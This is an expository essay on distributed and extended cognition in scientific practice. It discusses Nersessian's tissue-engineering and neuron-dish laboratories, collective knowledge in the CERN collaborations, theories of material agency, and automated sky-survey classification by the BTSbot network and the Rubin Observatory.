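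One new doctoral student wanted to put constructs into the flow loop, and had to learn its history before she could change it. She told the interviewers how her predecessor had altered one part to reduce bacterial contamination. Constructs are thicker and less even than the layers of cells the loop had held before. She and another new student changed the width of the slit that holds the spacers, so that the liquid would flow past the tissue more like blood in a vessel. The researchers also cut the tubular constructs open and laid them flat. They reasoned that this would not affect the shear, because a cell is only about ten micrometres across, and over that distance the wall of a vessel is practically flat.

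Blood also stretches the walls of an artery with every heartbeat. The laboratory reproduced this with a bioreactor, a box of fluid in which constructs sit on silicone sleeves. An air pump raises and lowers the pressure of the liquid inside the sleeves, making them swell and shrink, which stretches the tissue. In an artery, moving blood causes the stretching, but in the bioreactor, as one researcher pointed out, the "fluid doesn't actually move". The flow loop reproduces the shear without most of the stretching. The researchers used the bioreactor mainly to strengthen young constructs, which they called "exercising the cells".

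Nersessian's group asked the laboratory's members to sort their apparatus into categories of their own. The members chose three, and the ethnographers later wrote a definition of each.

| Category | What it is for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Reproducing a process in the body under controlled conditions | Flow loop, bioreactor, construct |
| Instruments | Producing measurements as pictures, numbers or graphs | Confocal microscope, cell counter, mechanical tester |
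| Equipment | Helping with manual or mental labour | Pipette, flask, sterile hood, computer |

When asked which items mattered most, the newer students wanted to choose the pipette. This astonished the director, who thought the devices mattered most. But growing cells was the first skill newcomers had to learn, and holding a pipette at the wrong angle could ruin a culture. Nersessian agrees with the director insofar as she treats devices and instruments as cognitive artifacts, which store, transform or pass on representations, and treats everything else as support. However, the researchers grouped the computer with the flasks, so their categories do not quite match her division between things that take part in reasoning and things that only make it possible.

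The mechanical tester, which pulls rings of tissue apart to measure their strength, shows how closely tools and habits can fit together. Students had adapted it from equipment that another laboratory had discarded. The laboratory later bought an expensive commercial tester with a wider range of forces, but nobody used it because it had no chamber for the liquid that kept the rings from sticking together. Some years later, two newcomers turned the commercial tester into a device for compressing stem cells.

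### "Putting a thought into the bench top"

One researcher described the laboratory's method as "putting a thought into the bench top" and seeing whether it works. Nersessian's fullest example is the work of a student she calls A7. An implanted vessel would need a lining of endothelial cells that the patient's body would not reject. Immature versions of these cells, called progenitor cells, circulate in everyone's blood. A7's thought was that shear might make them behave like mature cells, which produce a protein that prevents clotting. She tested it as follows:

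1. She took progenitor cells from a baboon's blood and grew them on constructs.
2. She exposed them to shear in the flow loop, at either 15 dynes per square centimetre, as in a human artery, or about 1.
3. She connected a construct to tubing outside the baboon's body, which carried blood from an artery in its thigh to a vein.
4. A gamma camera recorded whether platelets, the blood components that begin a clot, settled on the construct. A radioactive tracer in the blood made them visible.
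5. She found that the cells needed the arterial level of shear to produce enough of the protein and prevent clotting.
6. She inferred that an implant lined with a patient's own progenitor cells might resist clotting if the cells first underwent arterial shear.

It took about three years to get from the hypothesis to the first of these experiments, and A7 ran them over the next two years. Nersessian calls such work distributed model-based reasoning, in which a person draws conclusions by manipulating linked models, some mental and some physical. Here the models included A7's understanding of cells and of fluid flow, the flow loop, the construct, and the baboon, which served as a model of a human patient.

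The gamma camera pictures directly support only a conclusion about baboon blood in a tube outside the body. To extend that conclusion to patients, A7 had to assume that human progenitor cells respond as a baboon's do, and that the cells would behave the same way in a permanent implant. Her constructs were also too weak to withstand the flow of blood, so she had to support them with an artificial sleeve that a surgeon would want to do without. She did not test the conclusion about patients. She called her arrangement an "experimental model that predicts" what would happen in real life, "or you hope that it would predict".

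To explain why such a hope can be reasonable, Nersessian uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of exemplification. A paint chip exemplifies a colour because it has that colour and refers to it. Similarly, the flow loop actually exerts shear on cells, rather than merely resembling a process that does. The researcher then has to ask whether the model's features are the ones that matter for her problem, and whether it lacks any others that matter. These are better questions than whether the model is similar to an artery, since anything is similar to an artery in some respect. But researchers can't use exemplification to determine in advance which features matter. Laboratory A spent nearly thirty years studying endothelial cells without their neighbouring cells before it could build a better model.

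### A dish of neurons and its simulation

Laboratory D was new when the ethnographers arrived. Its director wanted to find out how networks of neurons learn, whereas research on living neurons had concentrated on single cells. The laboratory's main device was the dish. To make one, researchers took between 15,000 and 60,000 neurons from the brains of embryonic rats, broke the connections between them, and spread them in a single layer over a grid of about sixty electrodes. The neurons grew new connections within about two weeks, and the electrodes could then record and stimulate their activity.

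The director held that nobody could tell whether a dish of neurons had learned anything unless it had some behaviour to change. The laboratory therefore connected dishes to simulated animals and to robots. The neurons' signals controlled the movements, and information about the results went back to the neurons as electrical stimulation. One robot, a drawing arm, toured the world as an art exhibit while its neurons stayed in the laboratory and exchanged signals with it by satellite.

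But the dishes kept producing bursts, in which neurons all over the dish fired at once without any stimulus. The researchers had borrowed the word "burst" from studies of single neurons and the idea of noise from engineering. They assumed that bursts were noise that hid or erased any learning. A student called D4 in the book spent about a year working out how to suppress the bursts with constant background stimulation. She then tried for six months to get the quiet dish to learn, but failed because its response to the same stimulus kept drifting.

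Meanwhile another student, D11, had started building a computer simulation of a dish. The director doubted that it would help, but let him try. D11 used 1,000 simulated neurons with 50,000 connections. Each neuron added up the signals it received from others, gradually lost what it had accumulated, and fired if the total reached a threshold. He took the model's parameters from published research on single neurons, brain slices and other laboratories' dishes. After nearly a year of adjustments, the simulation reproduced the published results for other laboratories' dishes, and then Laboratory D's own results.

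D11 could stop the simulation at any moment and measure the strength of every connection, which was impossible in the dish. The researchers' usual display gave each electrode a separate graph, but D11 drew the simulated neurons as a network and made films of activity spreading across it. When he watched the films repeatedly, he noticed that many bursts looked alike, and that there seemed to be only about ten types. His colleagues watched and agreed. If bursts came in a few stable patterns, they might be usable signals instead of noise.

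To describe the patterns, the group developed several new concepts, of which the most original was the centre of activity trajectory. It works like a centre of mass. The centre of activity at time t is the average position of the neurons, weighted by how much each is firing:

C(t) = Σ fᵢ(t)xᵢ / Σ fᵢ(t)

where xᵢ is the position of neuron i and fᵢ(t) is its rate of firing. Suppose that only two points in a row are active, at positions 1 and 8. If the first fires 30 times and the other 10 times, the centre is at (30 × 1 + 10 × 8)/40 = 2.75. If they then swap rates, it moves to 6.25. The total amount of firing has not changed, but the trajectory records that the activity has crossed the dish. D4 said that D11 had been "thinking like a wave", while the others had been thinking of a pattern.

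The group then had to transfer the concept to the living dish, where each electrode picks up several neurons at once. They replaced the individual neurons in the calculation with electrodes, and D11 was surprised that it worked. With the new measure, he and a third student, D2, looked for ways to train the network. They ran thousands of trials with simulated bodies before turning to the robotic arm. They succeeded by following a patterned stimulus with random background stimulation, instead of using the customary method of repeating the same stimulus. The arm learned to keep most of its marks within a set area. Nersessian describes this as the first demonstration of goal-directed learning by a dish of neurons with a body, though the researchers wrote more cautiously that their results "suggested" it.

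They could now control the network to some extent, but they could not explain how it learned. They had used the simulation to work out consequences of data that others had already published, not to collect new data about living neurons. Experiments with real dishes showed that some of those consequences held there too.

Nersessian thinks the group would probably never have arrived at the centre of activity trajectory without the simulation. The interviews show that the group arrived at it through the simulation, but it is less clear from them whether that was the only way. As D4 remarked, "the information was always there" in the recordings from the living dish, and the graphs had hidden it. A student at another university had already suggested dividing the grid into quarters to track how activity shifted. Perhaps a better display of the original recordings would have been enough. But nobody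 had made one, and D11 drew his display because he was building a network and wanted to see it.

### What building a model adds

Nersessian worked out much of her account of simulation with Sanjay Chandrasekharan, a postdoctoral researcher in her group. They argue that building an external model, and not only using one, changes what the builder can imagine. The builder of a simulation adds a component, runs the program, compares the output with data and corrects the model, and may repeat this thousands of times. Each run gives feedback about how the components interact, and the builder's mental model gradually comes to match the computer model. Modellers call the result a feeling for the model.

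A simulation lets its builder consider possibilities that nobody could work through unaided. A thought experiment usually presents one scenario, whereas the builder of a simulation can try a range of settings for its variables, including some that never occur in nature, and trace what produces each result. This may also help explain why one possibility and not another arose in nature.

Laboratory G provides some support for the argument. An engineer there who knew little biology built a model of how plants produce lignin, a tough substance in their cell walls, and Nersessian reports that the model led him to a fundamental biological discovery. His prior knowledge of plants is unlikely to explain the discovery. But he might have learned as much from someone else's finished model, so his success does not by itself show that building the model was essential.

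The dish simulation gives mixed evidence on this point. D11 built it and was the first to see the patterns. Yet D4, D2 and the director, who hadn't built it, changed their minds about bursts after watching his films and discussing them, so using a model can evidently change what people imagine too. Building may matter most for choices that a user never has to make, such as whether to draw the neurons as a network. To measure the difference, psychologists could ask some people to build a simulation and give others the finished program, allow both groups the same amount of time, and compare their hypotheses.

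The builder also benefits from being able to run experiments. Students in Laboratory C built computer models and also ran the experiments to test them. One student, C9, said she never had more than two or three unknown quantities to settle at a time, whereas most modellers in Laboratory G reported more than twenty. When her model behaved wrongly, she could find the part responsible and design an experiment on it, instead of trying combinations of values until the model fitted.

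### Skilled people with good tools

As with the *Palau*, a defender of embedded cognition can describe all of these cases as individuals using good tools. On this reading, A7 had a hypothesis, built apparatus to test it, and learned something from the result. D11 wrote a program, noticed a pattern on his screen, and told his colleagues.

Nersessian answers that people and models change each other, which "skilled person using a tool" fails to convey. She bases her idea of coupling on mechanics, where connected parts affect one another in a feedback loop. But feedback is too common to show that a model is part of the reasoning. A cook who tastes a soup, adds salt and tastes it again is in a feedback loop with the soup, but we wouldn't say that the soup does part of the cooking. The case for a simulation is stronger because it represents something and carries out steps that a person would otherwise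 have to imagine. That case, however, depends on what the simulation does, not on feedback. Nersessian acknowledges that cognitive science still needs to explain the mechanism that links inner and outer representations.

The evidence about the mental models is also indirect. The group's diagrams of A7's experiment show her mental models as components alongside the flow loop and the baboon, but the ethnographers could only infer those models from what she said and did. At one point A7 avoided an expensive redesign by attaching constructs to the flow loop with tubing. Nersessian guessed that the tubing on the baboon had given A7 the idea and asked her by e-mail, and A7 confirmed it. The guess is plausible, but people may well accept a good explanation of their own ideas even if it is false.

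The group adopted the distributed framework before collecting most of its data, and used it to decide what to record. It drew many of its categories from the interviews, but did not compare the framework with an account based on individuals to see which explained more.

The study makes a stronger case about how much an explanation has to include. D11's abilities alone don't explain the centre of activity trajectory. He combined his knowledge of statistics with a suggestion from the student at the other university and a measure of where bursts begin that D4 had developed for the living dish. Explaining the shape of the flow loop likewise requires knowing about the contamination of the early 1990s. The study partly provides the fieldwork that Vaesen asked for, although someone who thinks that all reasoning happens in heads can accept these explanations too.

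To go further, the approach would need to predict something that an account of individuals does not. Comparing two of the four laboratories suggests one such prediction. In Laboratory D everyone worked on the same kind of dish and could watch the same films, while Laboratory G's members mostly met their director one at a time. If shared models help groups form new concepts, as Nersessian believes, laboratories organized like D should produce more new concepts than laboratories organized like G, even when their members are equally able. Her data cannot settle this, because the two laboratories were working on different problems.

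## The collaboration itself as the one who knows

Nersessian could explain the new concept that came out of the neuron dish by naming a few people and saying what each contributed. Nobody could do that for the 2015 paper in which two collaborations at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, jointly reported the mass of the Higgs boson. It has 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions fill 24 of its 33 pages. Some had built parts of the detectors, some had written software to reconstruct particle paths, and some had worked on the final fit, so no author could have checked more than a fraction of the whole.

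In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with only 99 authors, none of whom had all the evidence for the result. He argued that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the group knew the result and its members did not. There is a good case for the second answer. If knowing something requires being able to justify it, and only the collaboration as a whole can justify the figure for the Higgs mass, then the collaboration is the epistemic subject, the one who knows.

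### Particle physicists and molecular biologists

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina came to a similar view by watching physicists at work. Her *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares experimental particle physics at CERN with a molecular biology group that began in Heidelberg. She started her fieldwork at CERN in 1987 and describes it in an earlier paper, *How Superorganisms Change*. She regularly attended and taped the physicists' meetings, read their internal notes and proposals, and collected several thousand pages of interviews.

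The biologists mostly worked on their own projects, at their own benches, under a laboratory head. The first author of a paper was normally the person who had done most of the work and the last was the head, so the order of names mattered to people's careers. When a procedure failed, a biologist tended to vary it and try again without finding out exactly what had gone wrong. The physicists put enormous effort into understanding the faults and limits of their own apparatus. Knorr Cetina named another paper, *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, after these two habits.

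At CERN, an experiment's name often appeared where a biologist would expect a person's name. One graph that Knorr Cetina reproduces compares measurements from "UA2" and "CDF", two experiments on different continents, without naming anyone who made them. Conference organizers invited experiments to send a speaker, who need not have worked on the results. When choosing a speaker, the physicists considered who had already had a turn, who was looking for a job and needed to be seen, and whose country was hosting the conference. At one of UA2's last meetings, in 1991, the person in charge handed round a list of everybody who had given a talk in the previous four years.

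People in the experiment reported to each other constantly, in formal meetings, in the "meetings after the meeting", in the cafeteria, and while jogging through the vineyards around CERN. They usually gave status reports, in which somebody summarized what a group had found out about a piece of equipment or a set of data. Knorr Cetina thinks these reports gave the experiment a kind of self-knowledge that was "collective and dispersed". People also made decisions largely through these reports. In 1989 the physicist in charge of online operations worried that an old computer would not last through the next run. He tried to get figures from the manufacturer showing how such machines deteriorate with age, instead of simply deciding whether to replace the computer. With those figures, his colleagues could have estimated how much data they would lose and compared the cost of repairs with the cost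 of a new machine, until one choice seemed obvious.

Knorr Cetina explains the difference between the two fields mainly by what it takes to get a result. A molecular biologist can take an experiment from beginning to end. A particle physicist needs a detector several storeys high, which many institutes have to build together, and an experiment can last up to twenty years. The institutes therefore have to become what she calls a "collective epistemic subject". In her usage, an "experiment" includes the detector as well as the physicists, and the work the detector requires largely determines everyone's timetable. She compares the collaboration to a colony of bees, although she points out that physicists, unlike bees, can leave and make a living elsewhere.

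Her evidence that the physicists worked and spoke in this way is strong, but it leaves open whether the experiment itself knew anything. Every status report had a speaker and an audience, so the people in the room could simply have learned from each other. Knorr Cetina sometimes means less by her mental vocabulary than it suggests. When she writes that collaborations "think" about the next generation of experiments, she explains in a note that participants refer to future experiments in their talk and practices. She also found plenty of individual ambition. While a new collaboration was forming, groups manoeuvred to get their own technology into the detector, and friendships broke up over it. She argues that the collective order generally prevails, though it must continually overcome participants' individual interests.

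### Authorship and review at CERN today

Collaborations have since grown from about a hundred physicists in UA2 to about 3,000 authors at any one time in ATLAS. To become an author, a newcomer has to do roughly 80 days of technical work for the experiment, such as calibrating part of the detector. After that, their name normally goes on every ATLAS paper, in alphabetical order, including papers on subjects they have never studied.

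Nobody can publish an ATLAS result alone. A small team does the analysis, and usually settles its method before looking at the data where a signal might appear. An editorial board of other members then questions the team, often for months. The draft goes to the whole collaboration, any member can comment, and the team has to respond. CMS has a similar system.

Prizes have also begun to recognize whole collaborations. The Nobel Prize in Physics cannot go to more than three people, and in 2013 it went to two theorists, François Englert and Peter Higgs, for work that had led physicists to look for the Higgs boson. In 2025 the Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics went to four collaborations at CERN's collider, with 13,508 members between them.

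Author lists are weaker evidence for a collective knower than they look. They show how physicists have agreed to share credit, and a physicist who calibrated a detector in 2013 may have no idea how a later team used its data. Collaborations also keep track of individual work. Internal notes name the people who did each analysis, and senior physicists describe individual contributions in letters of recommendation. The review system matters more to the case for a collective knower. Readers trust an ATLAS paper largely because thousands of well-informed people had a chance to object to it, an assurance no author could supply alone.

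### Why Hutchins says that groups literally remember

Hutchins rejected the objection that his description of the *Palau*'s navigation team was only a metaphor. He wrote that there is "nothing metaphorical" about calling the ship's log a memory, or about describing the erasing of pencil lines from a chart as forgetting. Someone might make the same objection about a collaboration, and say that it "knows" the Higgs mass only in the sense in which a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm.

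His main reason is that psychologists took this vocabulary from people working with visible symbols. Alan Turing, for example, modelled the abstract machine he described in 1936 on a person calculating with pencil and paper. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins recalls having accused cognitive science, on these grounds, of making a "category error" by mistaking what a person can do with tools and colleagues for what the person can do alone.

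He also thinks that a process is cognitive because of how its parts work together. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh extend Clark and Chalmers's reasoning about notebooks to groups. A process is not cognitive just because it happens in a brain, and it can still be cognitive when it is spread across several brains.

Finally, Hutchins argues that groups have cognitive properties that their members lack. His encyclopedia article *Cognition, Distributed* describes simulations he made with Brian Hazlehurst, in which small neural networks stood for individuals. Networks that had to describe things to each other developed shared words and then short conventional sequences of words, the beginnings of syntax. Networks that learned without having to communicate also came to represent their world, but developed nothing like these sequences.

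Another of his simulations, in *Cognition in the Wild*, bears more directly on science. Each simulated individual had to interpret the same ambiguous situation. When the individuals communicated heavily from the start, they quickly settled on one interpretation and held to it against the evidence more stubbornly than any of them would have alone. They did better when they formed separate opinions before talking. This is also a reason to have two large detectors at CERN. In 2012 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations searched for the Higgs boson separately and kept their results from each other until shortly before announcing them.

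These are good reasons to study how groups remember and reason, but they do not yet show that a group can know something. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, separates the claim that a ship's team with its equipment computes from the claim that it has a form of agency. He finds both in Hutchins, who attributes perception, error detection and even self-reflection to the team, but someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. The ship's log literally stores a bearing, as a library stores information, and would go on doing so if everybody on board fell asleep, so we need an account of what knowing is before we can say who knows the bearing.

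### Pritchard's three tiers

On the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's account, a person knows something when her true belief is significantly due to her own cognitive ability. If a brain lesion happened to cause true beliefs, she would not have knowledge, however reliable the lesion was, because her ability would play no part in producing those beliefs. But her ability need not be the largest factor. Somebody who learns a fact from an expert can know it even though her belief is true mostly because of the expert's ability, provided she has the sense not to believe just anyone.

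Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, uses this test of credit to distinguish three kinds of social knowledge in science.

| Kind of knowledge | What deserves credit for the true belief | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Socially facilitated | A scientist's own judgement, with help from colleagues | The scientist |
| Socially extended | A scientist's thinking, which has come to include a colleague's work | The scientist |
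| Distributed | A process that belongs to the team as a whole | The team, perhaps without any of its members |

He imagines a scientist who relies on a colleague for an instrument's calibration readings. If she knows the colleague's record and would notice an obvious mistake, her knowledge is socially facilitated. If instead the two have worked together for years and constantly adjust to what the other does, the colleague's work might become part of her own thinking, as the notebook is supposed to be part of Otto's. Her knowledge would then be socially extended, though it would still belong to her.

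Only distributed knowledge requires a group agent with beliefs of its own. Since the other two kinds are also thoroughly social, Pritchard challenges anyone who believes in irreducible group knowledge to show that a real collaboration has it and not one of the weaker kinds. He leaves open that someone could, but he sees nothing in Knorr Cetina's description of CERN that requires more than individual physicists who know things and depend heavily on each other.

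Pritchard finds support in an objection that K. Brad Wray raised against socially extended knowledge. When a team member is found to have falsified data, the others insist that this person alone is to blame. Wray infers that the lines of individual responsibility existed all along, even in a close team. Pritchard thinks this does not undermine socially extended knowledge, which belongs to individuals. A member who made up results contributed nothing to the team's successes, so the process involved fewer colleagues than everybody had supposed. The objection does count against a group agent over and above its members, because defenders of distributed knowledge want to assign responsibility to that agent.

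A physicist can have the years of close adjustment that Pritchard describes with a handful of colleagues, but not with 3,000. By his test, most of the physicists who signed the Higgs boson paper therefore have only socially facilitated knowledge of the boson's mass. Like a physicist in another field who reads the paper, they trust a careful process that they understand fairly well. Pritchard can accept this, and it gives him an answer to Hardwig, since on his view people can know things without having all the evidence. His view also makes a pure case of group knowledge hard to find at CERN, because as soon as a collaboration has a result, somebody reads it and seems to know it.

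### Palermos on what members do for each other

A defender of group knowledge can grant that individual members know the result and still ask where its reliability came from. The philosopher Orestis Palermos bases his case on the source of that reliability. He distinguishes a collaboration from a jury, which forms a view by combining its members' opinions. In a research team, people keep changing what the others do. For example, a question from an editorial board leads the analysts to run a new check, which reveals something odd about the detector, and the people who maintain the detector then raise a question that nobody on the board had thought of.

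Palermos (2020) calls his view distributed virtue reliabilism, and it combines four claims:

- Beliefs that a collaboration produces are reliable and responsibly formed because its members interact.
- That reliability and responsibility are properties of the group.
- The collaboration is therefore an epistemic group agent.
- What it knows is a special kind of group knowledge.

The first two claims fit a good deal of evidence. The navigation teams that Seifert and Hutchins watched made many errors but caught nearly all of them, and no sailor was as reliable as the team. But a group can have a property that its members lack without being an agent, just as a bridge can carry a load that would break any one of its girders. Mutual influence does not make a group an agent either, since friends who argue about where to eat also keep changing each other's minds. Palermos can reply that ATLAS has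 a reliable collective ability and the friends do not. That ability explains why ATLAS's results deserve trust, but it leaves open whether ATLAS also has the beliefs that Pritchard asked for.

Palermos replied directly to Pritchard in *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, with a practical argument rather than a metaphysical one. Sometimes a collaboration fails because information did not reach the people who could have used it. If we hold only individuals responsible, we might replace all of them without fixing the problem, so Palermos argues that we should hold the group responsible too. He does not think this excuses its members, and in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations* he looks for ways in which they might still be responsible when the group is.

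One mistake illustrates both Palermos's argument and Wray's. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration in Italy announced that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Some members thought the announcement premature and declined to sign the paper. Months later, the collaboration traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected optical fibre. After a divisive vote of no confidence, the spokesperson and the physics coordinator resigned. As Wray would expect, people looked for individuals to hold responsible. Palermos's worry is that replacing two leaders does not ensure that the next group will check its cables or listen to members who have doubts.

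Palermos is right that somebody should look at how a collaboration communicates, but doing so doesn't require a collective knower. Physicists can reform their review procedures without holding the collaboration responsible, just as engineers redesign an unsafe junction without holding the junction responsible. Giere thinks that one can describe the whole of CERN as a cognitive system and attribute agency only to the people in it. Palermos's argument would be stronger if he could point to a failure for which it made sense to blame the collaboration, not just to change it.

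### Latour and Pickering on the agency of things

Knorr Cetina included the detector in the experiment. Bruno Latour and the sociologist Andrew Pickering say that things such as detectors act. They use "agency" for something much less demanding than knowledge, so their claim is not a more extreme version of hers.

For Latour, an actor is anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. A speed bump is an actor because drivers slow down for it, as they would for a police officer. Unlike the officer, the bump has no intentions, but Latour does not require an actor to have them. He applies the idea to Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation in the 1850s. At first Pasteur had only a list of effects, such as a grey deposit and sugar turning into lactic acid. Through trials, he came to attribute these effects to a living ferment. In Latour's account, the ferment was a participant, along with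 Pasteur and his laboratory, because what it did in the trials helped determine what Pasteur could say.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected in 1992 that this leaves the analyst dependent on the scientists. A sociologist who wants to report what a ferment did has to ask a biologist, and so has to take the biologist's side in any dispute about it. Latour can describe how Pasteur convinced people that the ferment existed, but if he adds that the ferment itself took part, he is relying on Pasteur's science.

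Pickering, who trained as a physicist, set out his version in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). He uses "material agency" to mean that the world does things to us, as a storm does, whether or not anybody has a theory about it. Scientists build machines to capture this agency. They set a machine up, stand back to see what it does, then step in again to change it. Pickering calls this alternation a dance of agency. When the machine fails to do what they wanted, which he calls resistance, they accommodate it by altering the machine, their theory or their aims.

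His best-known example is the bubble chamber, which Donald Glaser invented in 1952. A charged particle that passes through a superheated liquid leaves a trail of bubbles. Glaser wanted to use the chamber to study cosmic rays, partly so that he could keep working on a small scale and avoid the big teams then forming around accelerators. A particle's arrival could trigger the older cloud chamber, but the liquid in a bubble chamber had to be ready before the particle came, and nobody can predict when a cosmic ray will arrive. Accelerators deliver particles on schedule, so Glaser took his chamber to one. Before long, other physicists were building chambers so large that they needed teams of their own.

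Unlike Latour, Pickering holds that only people make plans and pursue goals. The chamber had agency in his sense, because what it did and failed to do changed what Glaser could achieve and even how he worked. It did not have epistemic agency, the capacity to form, justify and answer for claims to knowledge, and neither Latour nor Pickering needs to say that it did. So their proposals do not support the idea that a collaboration itself can know something. A reader could accept that the bubble chamber helped push a physicist who preferred small experiments into big science, and still think that everything learned from it was known by Glaser and his colleagues.

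## Extending one scientist versus describing a whole system

To explain what Glaser found out, we can start with him, following Toon's argument for extended perception, and ask whether he perceived only his photographs of the tracks or also, through the camera and the chamber, the particle itself. We can also start with the task of detecting particles, as Hutchins started with navigation on the *Palau*, and ask which people and things performed it. Starting with a person guarantees that the explanation will have an observer at its centre, while starting with a task leaves open whether it will have one person there, several or nobody.

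Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, draws this contrast. He regards extended cognition as one kind of cognition. A person's thinking sometimes reaches beyond the skin, and researchers can investigate when it does. He regards distributed cognition as a way of looking at all cognition, since even what happens inside one brain can be treated as the interaction of many parts. He accepts that no experiment could prove or disprove a way of looking, but he thinks research can discover whether a particular system has a centre by finding where information flows most densely.

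A queue at a shop counter seems to have no centre in this sense. It records the order in which people arrived, although each person only has to remember who is in front. Hutchins's team used eye trackers to record two airline pilots in a Boeing 787 simulator, and this pair had something more like two centres. While the first officer read the next leg of the route aloud from a chart, the captain was already looking at the blank space on the flight computer where the name of the next waypoint belonged. The first officer then looked there too and began to enter the name. We could start with either pilot and treat the other as part of the surroundings, and the recording gives us no reason to prefer one over the other.

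### What it means to be at the centre

Clark (2010), in *Finding the Mind*, argues that people are at the centre of their own extended minds. A person's thinking can include a notebook or a sheet of paper, but the brain brings these things together and coordinates them. Hutchins had objected that cultural practices do most of this organising. Nobody who does long multiplication on paper invents the columns, the digits or the habit of working from right to left. Clark replies that a culture provides the method, the paper and years of schooling, while the brain coordinates eye, hand, memory and page during the minute that the sum takes. He sees no conflict between the two claims, because they concern different timescales.

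Davies and Michaelian (2016), in *Identifying and individuating cognitive systems*, propose leaving agents out of the definition altogether. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a cognitive task by picking out an input of information and an output that depends on it, such as a question and its answer.
2. Find something that helps to produce the output from the input. It may be a person, but it may also be a robot or one area of a brain.
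3. Add everything that is connected to it by a flow of information and that generates, stores, manipulates or transmits representations relevant to the task.

By this method, Otto's notebook is part of the system that finds the museum, but not of the system that follows the plot of a film while he sits with the notebook in his hand. A whiteboard in a locked room next door is not part of someone's long division, even if the answer is written on it, because no information passes between the whiteboard and the person. Information only needs to flow in one direction, so an instrument can be part of the system without responding to its user.

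Davies had worked on Nersessian's study of Laboratory A, and the paper's main example comes from there. A researcher called A10 wanted to know how shear had changed the shape of some endothelial cells. He marked a protein in the cells with a fluorescent tag and put them under a confocal microscope, which produced an image on a screen. The microscope's software helped him turn the image into numbers, such as the angles at which the cells lay. Davies and Michaelian compare this with a theory of mental imagery which says that the brain turns a stored description into a picture to learn something new from it. For example, someone may have to picture a capital D to work out the shape of the white space inside it. They object that if we start with A10, his brain "takes credit" for changes of representation that the microscope made and that he knew nothing about.

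A10's own description gives him a larger part than this suggests. He said he traced around a cell to get its geometry and used a line to follow the angle of most of the filaments, so he was still judging where the cell ended and which way the filaments ran. Clark can also accept that the equipment did most of the work, because by the centre he means whatever brings the parts together, as a conductor does for an orchestra without playing an instrument. The dispute is therefore partly about what "centre" means. Information may flow most densely through one part of a laboratory while another part does most of the work, and the person who set it all up may be somewhere else.

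The choice of starting point still affects how we describe research. The table compares the two starting points in five respects. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* notes that related approaches usually keep the individual organism as their main unit of study, and that distributed cognition is the exception.

| | Starting from a person | Starting from a task |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of study | A scientist, with any tools that her perception or reasoning includes at the time | All the people and things that perform the task |
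| What counts as observation | Somebody perceives something, perhaps through an instrument | The system detects something and produces a record or report of it |
| Where an error is | In what the scientist perceived or concluded | In a component, or in what passed between components |
| Who owns the result | The scientist | The description of the task does not settle this |
| What happens when a person is replaced | A different observer takes over | The same system goes on with a new part, if it still performs the task |

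### A biologist at a light microscope

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether the cells in an onion root are dividing. She puts a thin slice under a light microscope, focuses until the chromosomes are sharp, sees that some are separating, and makes a note. If we start with her, and Toon is right, she perceives the chromosomes with a perceptual system that includes the microscope. We could instead start with the task, whose input is light from the slice and whose output is her note. The system then has almost the same parts: the microscope, her eyes and brain, her hand on the focus, and the page.

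The two descriptions also give similar answers to the other questions. If dirt on the lens leads her to report a structure that isn't there, we could say that she misperceived the cell or that one component of the system was dirty, and in both cases somebody should clean the lens. The result is hers, since nobody else was involved. If a student takes over, we can describe the student as a new observer or as a new part of the system, but either way the results will be worse until the student learns what to look for.

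The descriptions begin to differ when another person contributes. Suppose a technician prepares and labels two slides, one from a chemically treated root and one from an untreated root, and the biologist reports that the treated cells have stopped dividing. The labels are representations relevant to that task, so Davies and Michaelian would include the technician who wrote them in the system. Someone who starts with the biologist would more naturally say that she saw the cells for herself and took the technician's word for which slide was which. If the technician mixed up the labels, the system gave the wrong answer even though the biologist saw everything correctly.

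### A sky survey that selects before anyone looks

The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey that uses a robotic telescope in California, looks for changes in the night sky. One of its projects tries to classify every bright transient it finds beyond our galaxy. A transient is an object, such as a supernova, that appears and then fades. People used to choose the candidates by looking through images, which they called scanning. Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *BTSbot*, introduced a neural network to do this for them. The full sequence can now run as follows:

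1. The telescope photographs part of the sky, and software subtracts an earlier picture of the same area, so that mainly the changes remain.
2. The software issues an alert for each change, which produces more than 100,000 alerts a night.
3. BTSbot uses the images and other data in an alert to give it a score from 0 to 1 as a possible bright transient.
4. If the candidate looks promising, the software requests an observation from a robotic spectrograph, which spreads the object's light into its component colours.
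5. Further software classifies the object from its spectrum and publishes the result.

*The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot* (2024) reports the first transient to go from detection to public classification with "zero human action".

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began a ten-year survey on 30 June 2026, produces too much data for people to scan by eye. According to Space Daily's *A camera the size of a small car* (2026), the camera takes a new image every 40 seconds and the survey can issue up to seven million alerts a night. At one alert a second for eight hours, a person could look at 28,800, so checking them all would take more than 240 people. According to Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026), the telescope reopened only on the last night of that week, after staff had spent eleven nights repairing the camera's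 chiller. The software still found 23,301 good candidates for changes in 17 visits, or pointings of the telescope. By Davies and Michaelian's method, the chiller is not part of the cognitive system because it handles no representations, even though the survey stopped without it.

If we start with a person, nobody observed the supernova that the Zwicky software classified by itself. An astronomer who reads the report the next morning learns about it much as she would from a colleague's e-mail. It is hard to say that her perception extends through the telescope, because she did not point it and may have been asleep, and everyone else who receives the alerts would have an equal claim to it. Toon's example of the Martian does not solve this problem. If the Martian had a telescope in its head that searched the sky while it slept, discarded nearly everything, and left it a written list in the morning,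 few people would say that it had seen the supernovae on the list.

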